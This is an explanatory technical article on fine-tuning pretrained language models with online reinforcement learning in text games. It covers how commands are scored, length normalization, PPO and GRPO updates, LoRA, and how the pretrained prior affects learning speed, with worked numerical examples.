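# What online reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of language models in text games reveals about learned behaviour

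## Text games, pretrained models and reinforcement learning

A text game, or text environment, is a simulated world that describes its state and accepts actions in words. Since 2023, researchers have used these games to train large language models by reinforcement learning. The model picks an action, the game returns a new description and sometimes a reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make actions that led to reward more probable. Because the model has already learned a lot from ordinary text, researchers can use the games to find out what reward adds to behaviour it partly had already, and whether the addition holds outside the game.

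Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, built BabyAI-Text, a text version of an older grid world called BabyAI. One of their test prompts sets the goal "go to the green ball" and lists the game's six commands: turn left, turn right, go forward, pick up, drop and toggle. It then describes a wall two steps to the left, a yellow key one step left and one forward, a red box two steps right and two forward, five other keys and balls at stated distances, and the green ball three steps straight ahead. The right command is "go forward". After two such moves, the agent (whatever chooses the commands, here the language model) is directly in front of the ball and receives a reward, while every earlier step earns zero.

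In reinforcement learning, the description is called an observation and the command an action. An episode is one run of the game, from a fresh layout to success or the step limit. In BabyAI-Text the reward depends on speed. An agent that succeeds after $N$ steps, with a limit of $H$, receives $1 - 0.9N/H$. The reward is nearly 1 for a quick success, 0.1 for a success on the last permitted step, and 0 for a failure. Because the reward comes only at the end of the episode, the training algorithm has to work out which earlier actions contributed to it.

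The game's rules fix how each action changes its complete state, but the agent also has to act on only a partial description of that state, which researchers call partial observability. A room measures eight tiles by eight, but the description covers only a six-by-six area in front of the agent, so it omits a ball behind the agent. To compensate, Carta and colleagues put the last three observations and the last two actions into every prompt as a short-term memory.

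The rule that gives each available action a probability in a given situation is the policy, written $\pi(a|s)$ for action $a$ in situation $s$. Training looks for a policy with a high expected return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted:

$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. An action's Q-value is the return that an agent can expect after taking it. The value of a situation is the average of the Q-values of all actions, each weighted by its probability under the policy. *Language Model-In-The-Loop* (2023) describes an action's advantage as its Q-value minus the value of the situation. The advantage measures how much better or worse the action is than what the policy would do there on average.

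### What pretraining supplies and what reward changes

In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts a language model's weights until the model gives high probability to each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large collection of documents. This procedure doesn't reward reaching a green ball, but the documents contain a great deal about keys, doors and kitchens, and a player needs that kind of knowledge. *Interactive Fiction Games* (Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a locked chest. A human player knows at once that some key will open it and that there is probably something useful inside, while an agent without this background has no more reason to open the chest than to eat it.

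Background knowledge can also mislead a model. *True Knowledge Comes from Practice* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated kitchen in which a cutting board holds only one item at a time. A language model may keep trying to put the tomato and the lettuce on the same board, which would be sensible in most kitchens. Carta and colleagues use the term functional grounding for the remedy, which is to align a model's use of words with how an environment behaves so that the model can act there.

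One way to adapt a model is supervised fine-tuning, which trains it further on examples of correct output. In games, this is called behavioural cloning, and the model learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. The recordings don't change in response to what the model does, so the model gets no evidence about where its own mistakes lead.

In online reinforcement learning, the agent learns from episodes it plays during training instead of from a fixed dataset. The current policy plays, the rewards for its actions determine the update, and the updated policy plays the next episodes. The training data therefore change along with the policy. An agent that never tries "toggle" in front of a locked door will never collect the reward for opening one. The starting point matters so much because the model's initial probabilities determine which actions the agent tries first, and so what it can learn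 from.

Reinforcement learning for chat assistants usually means training on human preference ratings. People judge the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and its predictions serve as the reward. Carta and colleagues use the same family of algorithm but point out that the model's environment is different. In preference training, each action is one more token, and the next state is the old text with that token appended, so no outside world determines the next state. In BabyAI-Text, "go forward" may move the agent or leave it standing at a wall, and the model gets that information only from the next description. Preference training also needs a learned model of human judgements to supply the reward, whereas a game, as Tan and colleagues note, has its own reward.

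### The environments

The tasks in BabyAI-Text are mostly spatial. They include going to an object, picking one up, putting one next to another, unlocking a door with the key of the right colour, and doing two of these in a stated order. Each episode has a new random layout and includes objects irrelevant to the task.

Tan and colleagues trained their agents in two settings where a single action, such as "pick up the tomato", can combine many small movements. In Overcooked, the agent works in a seven-by-seven-tile kitchen and makes either a tomato salad or a tomato and lettuce salad. It receives 0.2 for chopping a correct ingredient and 1 for delivering the right dish, and loses 0.1 for a wrong delivery and 0.001 for every time step. VirtualHome is a furnished house. In one task, the agent heats a pancake in the microwave. In the other, it has to sit on the sofa with the television on and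 chips and milk nearby, and it must put something down along the way because it cannot switch on the television with both hands full. In both VirtualHome tasks, the agent receives a reward only when it finishes.

*Text-based RL Agents with Commonsense Knowledge* (Murugesan, Atzeni and colleagues, 2020) presents TextWorld Commonsense, a tidying game in which the agent earns points for putting objects where people usually keep them, such as an apple in the refrigerator. The easy games involve one object in one room, and the hard ones involve six or seven objects in up to two rooms. Ten annotators rated whether the "correct" places made sense to them, and 669 of 700 ratings were favourable. The game is designed so that reward agrees with common sense, whereas the two differ in the case of the cutting board in Overcooked.

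Jericho is a collection of adventure games written for human players, including *Zork*, and uses each game's own score as the reward. Gruppi, Murugesan and colleagues trained agents on both Jericho and the tidying games in *On the Effects of Fine-tuning Language Models for Text-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They point out that a Jericho game, unlike the tidying games, may not state its final goal at the start, so the player has to discover it. The number of possible commands adds to the difficulty. Hausknecht and colleagues calculate that a vocabulary of 700 words allows 240 billion four-word commands, of which perhaps a hundred would change anything at a given moment. Jericho can find these valid actions by trying candidate commands, checking whether each one changes the game world, and restoring the saved game each time.

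*ALFWorld* (2020) introduced the last of the recurring environments, also called ALFWorld, which turns the household tasks of a visual benchmark into text. For example, the agent reads that it is in a room with an armchair and a coffee table, and that it must put a pillow in the armchair. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) lists ten kinds of command for ALFWorld, including going to, taking, opening, heating, cooling and cleaning things.

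### DRRN, the baseline without pretraining

To judge how much pretraining helps a model play a text game, researchers need to compare it with an agent that has had no pretraining. The usual choice is the deep reinforcement relevance network (DRRN) from *Deep Reinforcement Learning with a Natural Language Action Space* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2015). It has two small neural networks. One turns the description of the situation into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for the text of each possible action. A simple operation such as the inner product then combines the two lists into an estimate of that action's Q-value. The agent samples an action, giving higher probability to those with higher estimates.

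It learns from its errors of estimation. Suppose the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$, earns $r$ and lands in $s'$. The update shrinks the difference

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a),$$

that is, the gap between the old estimate and what the agent now has reason to expect. All weights start out small and random, so at first the estimates hardly differ and the agent explores almost evenly. It has to learn what the words mean and how the game works at the same time, both from reward.

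The DRRN that Carta and colleagues trained has about one million parameters, while their main language model has 780 million. DRRN also stores past steps and reuses them, including steps that an older version of its policy took, so its learning is not strictly online. A gap in performance between DRRN and a language model could therefore come from size, architecture or algorithm as well as from pretraining. Carta and colleagues partly addressed this by also training copies of their language model with most or all of the pretrained weights replaced by random ones, which isolates the effect of pretraining much better.

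### Prior, drift and disposition

The pretrained prior consists of the probabilities a language model gives to the available actions after pretraining, before any reward from the game, and the internal representations behind those probabilities. In the green ball example, the probabilities are six numbers that add up to one.

Drift is the change in those probabilities or representations relative to the prior. If training raises the probability of "go forward" and lowers that of "drop" on the green-ball prompt, the policy has drifted on that prompt. Gruppi and colleagues looked for drift in representations by comparing a model's word vectors (the numbers that stand for a word inside the model) before and after training on *Zork*.

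A disposition is a tendency to choose in a certain way, including in situations outside training. The term does not imply that the model has wishes or experiences. Drift alone does not establish a disposition, because a policy may have changed a great deal on its training prompts and hardly at all elsewhere, or it may have learned to react to one particular phrasing. To show a disposition to approach the named object, the model would need to make the same choice with unfamiliar objects, with differently worded commands, and in a differently built game.

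Text games suit this kind of question because researchers can inspect so much of what happens in them. When the actions form a short list, a researcher can write down the entire policy for a situation, which is impossible in free conversation. The reward is a known formula, so researchers know what training favoured. They can also give the model the same prompt before, during and after training. Carta and colleagues gave their model eleven fixed prompts, including the green-ball prompt, at every update and recorded the probability of each command. Researchers can even change one rule of the world and leave the rest alone. In one experiment, Carta and colleagues swapped the effects of "turn left" and "turn right", which put the model's prior in direct conflict with the reward.

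The drawback is that these worlds are small and simple. Most real tasks have mixed and partly unknown incentives, unlike a grid of coloured balls with a known reward.

### From GLAM to agents that reason first

Carta and colleagues introduced GLAM (grounded language models) in 2023 and described their work as the first study of functional grounding through online reinforcement learning. They used Flan-T5, mainly the 780-million-parameter version, which chose among the listed commands according to the probability it assigned to each phrase. In 2024, Tan and colleagues introduced TWOSOME, which used the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA-7B and the longer, more varied commands of Overcooked and VirtualHome. Both methods used PPO, an algorithm that limits how far a single update can change the policy.

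Both models are now old, and they were small even for their time, in large part because scoring every command takes a lot of computation. The model has to run once per command at every step, and Carta and colleagues write that this limited them to one environment and rather small models.

By 2025 and 2026 the typical set-up had changed. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models of three and seven billion parameters in five environments: BabyAI, ALFWorld, a web shop, a search task and a crafting game. Their agents follow ReAct, a pattern introduced in 2022 as a way of prompting, in which the model writes out some reasoning before giving each command. The training algorithm, GRPO, scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task, eight of them in this case.

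The newer agents use models not much larger than those in GLAM and TWOSOME, but the reward acts on more of their output. In GLAM and TWOSOME, it could only shift probability among a few phrases. In the newer agents, it also shapes the reasoning that the model writes before each command. Because nobody can list all the reasoning a model might write, researchers can't get a complete table of action probabilities for these agents and have to estimate the policy by sampling many attempts.

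## How a language model becomes a policy and is updated by reward

A language model produces probabilities for the next token, but playing a text game requires choosing a command. GLAM and TWOSOME use these probabilities to score the listed commands, and PPO then adjusts the weights. The scoring rule and the prompt shape the policy before the first reward arrives, so they affect any later comparison between the trained and pretrained models.

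### Scoring the allowed commands

Carta and colleagues considered several ways of getting a command out of a language model. The model could write freely, but then a program would have to decide what to do whenever the text matched no command. The researchers could also replace the model's output layer with action heads, a new layer with one output per command. This would give the probability of every command in a single run of the model, but the new layer would start with random weights. They chose action scoring, which keeps the pretrained output layer and works with any list of commands. SayCan, a 2022 system for planning robot tasks, had already used this method.

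The program appends each allowed command to the prompt and reads the probability of every token in it. The probability of the whole phrase is the product of these numbers. In the notation of Tan and colleagues, command $a_k$ consists of the tokens $w_k^1, \dots, w_k^{N_k}$, and $s$ is the prompt that describes the situation:

$$P_{token}(a_k|s) = \prod_{i=1}^{N_k} P(w_k^i \mid s, w_k^1, \dots, w_k^{i-1})$$

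These products don't add up to one, because the model also gives probability to countless other phrases. To get a policy, the program divides each command's product by the sum of the products for all the allowed commands:

$$\pi(a_k|s) = \frac{P_{token}(a_k|s)}{\sum_j P_{token}(a_j|s)}$$

In practice, both methods take the logarithms of the products and apply a softmax, a function that exponentiates every score and divides it by the total, which gives the same result. (The denominator in GLAM's published formula has plain probabilities where the logarithms belong, apparently a misprint.)

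Suppose a model must choose between two commands. "Pick up the tomato" has five tokens (pick, up, the, tom, ato) with probabilities 0.3, 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.98, and "serve the dish" has four (serve, the, d, ish) with probabilities 0.2, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.95. Multiplying the token probabilities gives about 0.0635 for the first command and 0.0760 for the second. Dividing each product by their sum gives a 45.5% probability of picking up the tomato and a 54.5% probability of serving the dish.

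The division hides how much probability the model gave to other text. Tan and colleagues list LLaMA-7B's token probabilities at the start of the tomato salad task, and multiplying them out gives the five available commands a combined probability of only about 4%. Action scoring scales that 4% up to 100%, so the agent can never choose something impossible, such as fetching a cucumber that the kitchen doesn't contain. The "prior" in these experiments therefore describes the model's preferences within a short list that the researchers wrote, and leaves out most of what the model would have written without that list.

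Running the model once per command takes a lot of computation. Carta and colleagues ran 32 copies of the game in parallel, each with six possible commands, so advancing every game by one step took 192 runs of the model. They spread the work over four copies of Flan-T5 on eight large graphics processors, and their experiments used almost 19,000 processor-hours in total.

### Length bias and two corrections

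A command's score is the product of its token probabilities, each below 1, so every additional token lowers it. Long commands therefore tend to score lower than short ones even when they make more sense. This bias had little effect in GLAM, whose commands are all about the same length. In Overcooked, however, "serve the dish" has four tokens and "put the lettuce on the second cutting board" has nine.

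Tan and colleagues tried two corrections. Token normalization divides the logarithm of the product by the number of tokens $N_k$, and word normalization divides it by the number of words $W_k$:

$$\log P_{token}^{tn}(a_k|s) = \frac{\log P_{token}(a_k|s)}{N_k}, \qquad \log P_{token}^{wn}(a_k|s) = \frac{\log P_{token}(a_k|s)}{W_k}$$

Dividing a logarithm by $N$ is the same as taking the $N$th root of the original number. In the invented example, token normalization takes the fifth root of 0.0635 and the fourth root of 0.0760, giving 0.576 and 0.525. "Pick up the tomato" now has a probability of 52.3%. Word normalization takes the fourth and third roots instead, giving 0.502 and 0.424, which raises the probability to 54.2%. The scoring rule therefore changes which command is preferred, even with the same model and situation.

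Token normalization favours words that a model splits into pieces. LLaMA-7B, for example, splits "chop" into "ch" and "op". According to Tan and colleagues, "ch" usually has a probability between 0 and 20%, but "op" then follows with a probability of 90 to 99%, because nothing else in the prompt starts with "ch". Token normalization counts the nearly certain "op" as a full token, which raises the average. Word normalization avoids this by counting "chop" as one unit.

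The measured effect can be much larger than in the invented example. The table below gives LLaMA-7B's untrained policy at one moment in the tomato and lettuce task. The agent is holding an unchopped lettuce and should put it on the second cutting board, since the first already holds the tomato.

| Command | No normalization | Token normalization | Word normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| serve the dish | 85.71% | 18.76% | 17.14% |
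| pick up the lettuce | 8.50% | 15.20% | 14.63% |
| put the lettuce on the first cutting board | 0.06% | 16.79% | 19.66% |
| put the lettuce on the second cutting board | 0.13% | 18.38% | 21.77% |

The agent would make the right move about once in 770 visits to this situation without normalization, and about once in five with word normalization. Serving the raw lettuce, the most likely action without normalization, incurs a penalty of 0.1 and sends the lettuce back to where it started.

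Besides removing the length bias, normalization takes roots of the scores, which pulls them all closer together and makes the agent explore more. At the start of the same task, "pick up the tomato" and "pick up the lettuce" are the same length, with five tokens and four words each. Yet word normalization changes their probabilities from 73.79% and 14.88% to 30.23% and 20.26%. The probability of picking up the onion, which the recipe doesn't need, rises from 10.58% to 18.60%.

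Tan and colleagues trained agents with all three scoring rules on their four tasks, with three runs each. Agents with word normalization learned the best policy in every task. Agents with token normalization also reached 100% success in every task by the end of training but took longer in the two Overcooked tasks. Without normalization, agents learned quickly at first in three of the tasks, but then their performance dropped suddenly and severely. Their final success rate averaged 67% in the tomato salad and television tasks, and the spread across runs is consistent with two perfect runs and one complete failure. They reached 100% in the pancake task and, despite the extreme probabilities in the table, in the tomato and lettuce task.

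Tan and colleagues trace such failures to a wrong but short command. In the tomato salad task, an agent that has just picked up the tomato gives "serve the dish" a probability of 31% without normalization. If it serves the raw tomato several times, it loses reward each time, and training may teach it to avoid the situation by never picking up the tomato. Length bias can also help. When the right command is "chop the lettuce", which is shorter than most of the alternatives, the unnormalized rule already gives it 72%, against 20% with word normalization, so learning can begin quickly.

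There were only three runs, and in two tasks a single run accounts for the gap in final success. The comparison also can't show whether agents trained more steadily because long commands were no longer at a disadvantage or because normalization made the starting policy less extreme overall. A control with unnormalized scores and a higher sampling temperature, which flattens all the probabilities, would separate these two effects, but the experiment didn't include one.

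Researchers studying drift therefore have to score the model the same way before and after training. Otherwise, a change of scoring rule alone could move a command's probability from 0.13% to 21.77%, which would look like a large effect of learning.

### How the prompt shapes the starting policy

Carta and colleagues used one simple prompt template and put little effort into its wording because they expected training to adapt the model to it. Tan and colleagues found that the wording of the description and the commands strongly influenced the initial policy, and they drew up four principles for wording prompts.

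The description should lead directly into the command, so the prompts end with phrases that a command naturally completes, such as "you should" or "the next step is to". Commands also need their articles. In "pick up tomato", the model assigns "tomato" an extremely low probability, because the carefully edited text it trained on would nearly always have "the" before the word.

The third principle is that the description should mention the things involved in the right action, because language models tend to give higher probability to words that have already occurred. The agent can't see the bowl at the start of the tomato salad task, so Tan and colleagues mention a bowl in the goal. In the harder task, the tomato and the lettuce each occur twice in the prompt and the onion only once, which helps keep the agent away from the onion.

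Fourth, the same action can have different names in different situations. An agent with empty hands sees the option "walk to the cutting board", which gets a probability of 0.09% without normalization. Once the agent is carrying the tomato, the same action is called "put the tomato on the cutting board" and gets 57.69%. Part of the increase comes from the new situation, but the wording also contributes a great deal, because "walk" is a very improbable first word in both situations.

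The same technique can make an action less likely. When there is nothing to serve or chop, the prompts include "serve nothing" and "chop nothing", which almost never get the highest probability. In the harder task, the researchers added the word "empty" to "take the bowl" to make the agent less likely to take the bowl too early. But the action was still unlikely later in the episode, when both chopped vegetables were on their boards and the agent needed the bowl. At that point, "empty" had a probability of only 0.09%, and the whole command had 0.54% without normalization and 7.01% with word normalization.

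These choices put some of the researchers' knowledge of the recipe into the starting policy, whose initial probabilities depend on the prompt and scoring rule as well as on LLaMA-7B. This makes it harder to credit pretraining alone when such an agent does well at the start, though the untrained and trained models can still be compared under identical prompts.

### From reward to advantage

After the agent acts, the training algorithm must determine which of its commands to make more probable. In BabyAI-Text, the only direct evidence is the reward of $1 - 0.9N/H$ for a success after $N$ steps, where $H$ is the step limit. Carta and colleagues multiply this reward by 20 during training so that the signal is strong enough. In an invented example with a limit of 64 steps, an agent that reaches the ball after 16 steps gets a reward of 0.775, which becomes 15.5 in training. A success after 48 steps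 would give a training reward of 6.5.

PPO compares such results with an estimate of the expected return from that situation onwards. The estimate comes from a value head, a small additional network that reads the language model's internal representation of the prompt and outputs one number. In GLAM, the value head has three hidden layers of 1,024 units. TWOSOME has a similar network, which reads the representation at the last token of the description, before any command. The value head starts with random weights, while the rest of the model already produces sensible text, so Tan and colleagues gave the value head a learning rate 20 to 50 times as high as the policy's. They discard it after training.

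Suppose the value head predicted 12 just before the last "go forward" in the invented episode. The advantage of that command would be $15.5 - 12 = 3.5$, and the update would make the command more probable. If the prediction were 17, the advantage would be $-1.5$, and the update would make the command less probable even though it led to success.

Commands earlier in the episode earn no reward themselves. For them, the algorithm looks at whether the situation improved. With $V$ for the value head's estimate, the surprise at step $t$ is

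$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

GLAM combines the surprises from the current step onwards into one estimate of the advantage, using a standard method called generalized advantage estimation:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Carta and colleagues set both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ to 0.99. With these settings, a surprise twenty steps later still counts for about two thirds of its size, so an early turn in the right direction can get credit for reaching the ball much later. A wasted turn in the same episode can still get a negative advantage if the value head assigns the new situation a lower value.

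The discount factor $\gamma$ can favour finishing quickly even when the game's own reward doesn't. VirtualHome gives a reward of 1 for finishing, whether early or late, and Tan and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.95. The shortest solution to the pancake task takes six commands, so the reward is worth at most $0.95^5$, or about 0.77, from the starting point, and each extra command reduces that value by another 5%.

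### The clipped PPO update

PPO takes a batch of recorded steps and compares the policy it is adjusting with the one that played them. For each step, it computes the ratio

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(a|s)}{\pi_{\theta_{old}}(a|s)},$$

where $\theta_{old}$ stands for the weights that produced the data and $\theta$ for the weights under adjustment. The ratio starts at 1. The algorithm then changes $\theta$ to increase the average of

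$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

in which $A$ is the advantage and the clip function holds the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. Both GLAM and TWOSOME set $\epsilon$ to 0.2.

If "pick up the tomato" had a probability of 54.2% and a positive advantage, the objective rewards raising the probability to about 65%, which is 1.2 times the old value. Beyond that point, the clipped term is constant, so this step gives no incentive to raise it further. With a negative advantage, the incentive to lower the probability ends at about 43%. The minimum in the formula keeps the correction active when the probability has moved the wrong way. For example, if the command had a positive advantage but updates for other steps had lowered its probability below 43%, the objective would still reward raising it. Clipping does not strictly limit how far the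 probability can move, because all situations share the same weights and an update for one can also change the probabilities in others.

The limit is proportional, so a rare command's probability can rise only slightly in each round. In the lettuce example, one round could raise the right command from 21.77% to 26% with word normalization, but only from 0.13% to 0.16% without it. If every round achieved the full factor of 1.2, the command would pass 50% after five rounds in the first case and 33 in the second. The actual difference would be larger, because the agent has to try a command before that command can have an advantage, and it tries rare commands less often. This is one way the pretrained prior, as converted into command probabilities by the scoring rule, affects the speed of learning.

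Because the policy comes from a softmax, a command can become more probable only if others become less probable. An update that raises the chosen command's score also lowers the scores of the alternatives, each in proportion to its current probability. In the unnormalized lettuce policy, "serve the dish" would take most of the decrease.

The full objective has two more terms. One trains the value head to predict returns more accurately. The other is a small bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability, and this bonus slows the loss of exploration. GLAM collects 1,280 steps, trains on them four times and then discards them. It repeats this cycle about 1,170 times in its main training run of 1.5 million steps. Tan and colleagues saw training become unstable when they reused data this way, so they trained on each batch only once.

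PPO limits how far each update moves the policy from its most recent version. After the first update, the ratio no longer includes the pretrained model, so rewards can gradually move the policy far from it. Keeping the policy near the pretrained model would require a separate term, such as a KL penalty, which Tan and colleagues mention but don't test.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

The two methods also differ in which weights the update may change. Carta and colleagues let it change the whole of Flan-T5, all 780 million parameters, along with the value head. For the much larger LLaMA-7B, Tan and colleagues used LoRA. A large weight matrix $W_0$ stays frozen, and training adds the product of two narrow matrices to it:

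$$W = W_0 + BA$$

$W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, where $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. For example, if $d = k = 4{,}096$ and $r = 8$, $B$ and $A$ together have about 66,000 entries, compared with nearly 17 million in $W_0$.

TWOSOME trains LoRA matrices with 4.2 million parameters in total, along with the value head's own layers. By Tan and colleagues' figures, the language model has more than a thousand times as many parameters as the LoRA matrices, compared with the twentyfold difference they describe as normal. Training so few parameters allowed them to run every experiment on a single graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory. They acknowledge that training a small PPO agent from scratch still takes far less time and compute than fine-tuning a language model.

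LoRA makes it easier to study what reward changes. The product of the added matrices is zero at the start, so the first policy is exactly that of the pretrained model under the chosen prompt and scoring rule. Everything the policy learned is in those matrices, and removing them restores LLaMA-7B. Tan and colleagues also left out dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, because it would make the action probabilities fluctuate even when the weights hadn't changed.

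Training a small number of parameters can still change behaviour substantially. In the tomato and lettuce task, LLaMA-7B went from never succeeding before training to always succeeding afterwards. LoRA restricts the form of the weight changes, but a modest shift in a few token probabilities can reorder a short list of commands.

### Free generation and GRPO

Many newer agents work without a list of scored commands. Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2025), in *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, trained the three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-3B on two grid games, Snake and Frozen Lake, which a program converted to text. At each step, a template turns the game's text description into a prompt, the model writes a completion containing reasoning and a command, and a parser extracts the command. If the parser finds no valid command, the agent does nothing that turn.

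The probability of a command is now the total probability of all the texts from which the parser would extract it. If $q$ is the prompt, $c$ a possible completion and $\psi$ the parser, then

$$\pi(a|q) = \sum_{c:\ \psi(c) = a} P(c|q).$$

This sum also depends on the sampling settings, so Dilkes and colleagues treat the model, sampling settings, template and parser together as the policy. Lowering the temperature makes the same model more predictable, much as the choice of normalization in TWOSOME changes how strongly the same LLaMA-7B favours some actions over others.

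A model that writes free text can make errors that a model choosing from a list of commands can't, so the reward has to discourage them. Dilkes and colleagues subtract 0.5 for each invalid action, 0.5 for each missing or misplaced tag separating the parts of the answer, and 0.5 for any text after the command. A further penalty grows from 0 to 0.5 as a response goes from 180 to 200 tokens. Reaching the goal in Frozen Lake earns 1, so a few formatting errors can outweigh a success. Part of any rise in this training reward may therefore come from tidier output rather than better play.

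GRPO replaces the value head with a comparison between attempts. The agent plays a group of $G$ episodes from the same starting state. If episode $j$ earns a total of $C_j$, its advantage is

$$A_j = \frac{C_j - \operatorname{mean}(C_1, \dots, C_G)}{\operatorname{std}(C_1, \dots, C_G)},$$

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose that two of eight attempts succeed with a reward of 1 and the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure one of about $-0.58$. If all eight fail in the same way, every difference is zero and the group provides no information about what to do better. The pretrained model therefore has to succeed, or at least fail to different degrees, some of the time.

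Dilkes and colleagues chose GRPO over PPO because it needs less memory, which leaves room for larger models or longer prompts, but it assigns credit less precisely. In their version, every token the model generated in an episode receives that episode's advantage. If an agent walks in a circle and then reaches the goal, training reinforces the circling as much as the final approach, whereas a good value head could have given the circling a lower advantage. Over many attempts, the effect of useless moves should average out because they also occur in failed attempts, but this requires a lot of data, and Dilkes and colleagues report high variance in training.

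To get more out of each group, they also tried training on only some of its episodes, more often choosing those with advantages far from zero, whether positive or negative. In the example with two successes, each success would be more likely to be chosen than each failure, because 1.73 is further from zero than $-0.58$. They report that this selection improved training.

The clipping works as in PPO but applies to individual tokens. Each token has its own ratio of new to old probability, whereas TWOSOME computes the ratio for an entire command, after normalizing probabilities over the list of commands. The objective is also divided by the number of tokens in the episode, so a single token counts for less in a long episode than in a short one. It includes a KL penalty for moving away from the original model.

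Free generation and GRPO are often used together, but neither requires the other. In *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025) had Qwen models write commands for TextWorld (a generator of text adventures) and ALFWorld without a list of allowed actions. They trained the models with PPO, GRPO and RLOO, another method that learns from sampled attempts. They report stable learning with all three algorithms, but the choice of algorithm mattered a good deal once they rewarded intermediate steps.

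Wang and Ammanabrolu attach the reward for each turn to the marker that ends it and give zero to the tokens before, because the game can only execute a finished command. They also exclude the game's descriptions from the training objective. These descriptions are part of the text the model reads, and the update would otherwise treat them as the model's choices and make it more likely to write them.

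GLAM and TWOSOME compare the listed action phrases only with one another, so training changes the probability of other text only as a side effect of the shared weights. If training halved the probability of every listed phrase as free text, GLAM's policy in the game would not change.

In the newer agents, the objective covers every token the model generates, so when an attempt succeeds, even irrelevant or mistaken reasoning within it becomes more probable. Rewarding only the outcome does not favour accurate or varied reasoning, so the reasoning can collapse into a few stock phrases. If such an agent starts to choose differently, the cause may be new reasoning, a new response to the same reasoning, or both. Researchers can distinguish these causes by giving the original and trained models the same reasoning and comparing the commands that follow.

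## How the pretrained prior affects the speed of learning

Reward can only strengthen an action that the agent has tried. If the pretrained model gives the right command a very low probability, the agent rarely tries it, so training has few successful attempts to reinforce. How much time a better prior saves depends on the algorithm, but it can be calculated exactly in one simple case.

### Learning time and the starting probability

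A simple example has one situation and two commands, one of which earns a reward of 1 and the other 0. A softmax over two scores gives the rewarded command a probability of $p$. Training uses plain policy gradient, the simpler method behind PPO. This method repeatedly changes the scores in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest.

The expected reward here is $p$ itself. Raising the right command's score increases $p$ at a rate of $p(1-p)$, and lowering the wrong command's score does the same. The algorithm therefore widens the gap between the scores at a rate of $2p(1-p)$. Each unit of widening raises $p$ by $p(1-p)$, so

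$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2p^2(1-p)^2.$$

A small $p$ slows learning twice. The agent seldom tries the right command, so the average update is small, and a given change in score barely moves a probability close to zero. Solving the equation gives the time that the right command needs to reach a probability of 0.5:

$$T(p) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{p} - \frac{1}{1-p} + 2\ln\frac{1-p}{p}\right]$$

Learning takes about 6.6 units of time from a starting probability of 0.1, 54 from 0.01 and 506 from 0.001. The length of a unit depends on the learning rate, so only the ratios matter. At low probabilities, learning takes about ten times as long when the starting probability is ten times lower.

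The formula assumes exact average gradients and infinitely small steps. PPO works from samples and rescales its updates, so a low starting probability can slow learning less than the formula implies. In the lettuce example from Overcooked, word normalization raised the right command's starting probability from 0.13% to 21.77%. By the formula, this cuts the learning time by a factor of about 130. Under PPO's clipping, the minimum learning time falls only from 33 rounds to five, not counting the wait for the agent to try the command.

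Most games require several correct commands in a row, so the probabilities of choosing each one multiply. An agent that picks the right command 80% of the time follows the six-command solution to the pancake task in 26% of episodes, while an agent that picks it 30% of the time does so in 0.07%. Agents can also succeed after detours and second tries, which raises both success rates, but the gap remains large.

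GRPO depends on the starting policy in a different way, because it learns only from differences within a group of attempts. If each of $G$ attempts succeeds independently with probability $p$, and success is the only thing the reward measures, the chance that a group has both successes and failures is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that eight attempts include both a success and a failure is about 8% at $p = 0.01$ and 83% at $p = 0.2$. It falls to 34% at $p = 0.95$, when the agent has nearly mastered the task.

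The formula applies to one task at a time, so an average success rate across tasks can overstate how many groups will be mixed. If a model wins half of its attempts at every game, nearly all of its groups will be mixed, but if it always wins half of the games and never wins the others, none will be, even though its average is the same.

Partial credit can help when successes are rare. Wang and Ammanabrolu used GRPO to train an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on SWE-Gym, a set of repair tasks from real software projects. The model solved 4% of the tasks before training. It reached 4.2% when trained with a reward only for passing every test of the repaired program, and 22% when the reward was the share of tests passed. With partial credit, failed repairs that pass different numbers of tests earn different rewards, so GRPO can learn from a group of attempts even when none succeeds.

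### The main comparison in BabyAI-Text

The most direct measurement of how much a language model's prior speeds up learning comes from GLAM. Carta and colleagues trained four kinds of agent for 1.5 million steps on a mixture of BabyAI-Text tasks, with eight irrelevant objects in every room and four runs per agent. The first two were Flan-T5 and DRRN. The third had Flan-T5's architecture and new action heads, but kept only the pretrained word embeddings (the vectors that represent words at the model's input) and started with all its other weights random. The fourth used PPO and, instead of a text description, received three grids of numbers giving the type, colour and state of each object in view.

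Flan-T5 succeeded in 80% of episodes after 250,000 steps and in 90% after about 600,000. After the full 1.5 million steps, the symbolic agent succeeded in almost 40%, while DRRN and the largely random network each succeeded in fewer than 20%.

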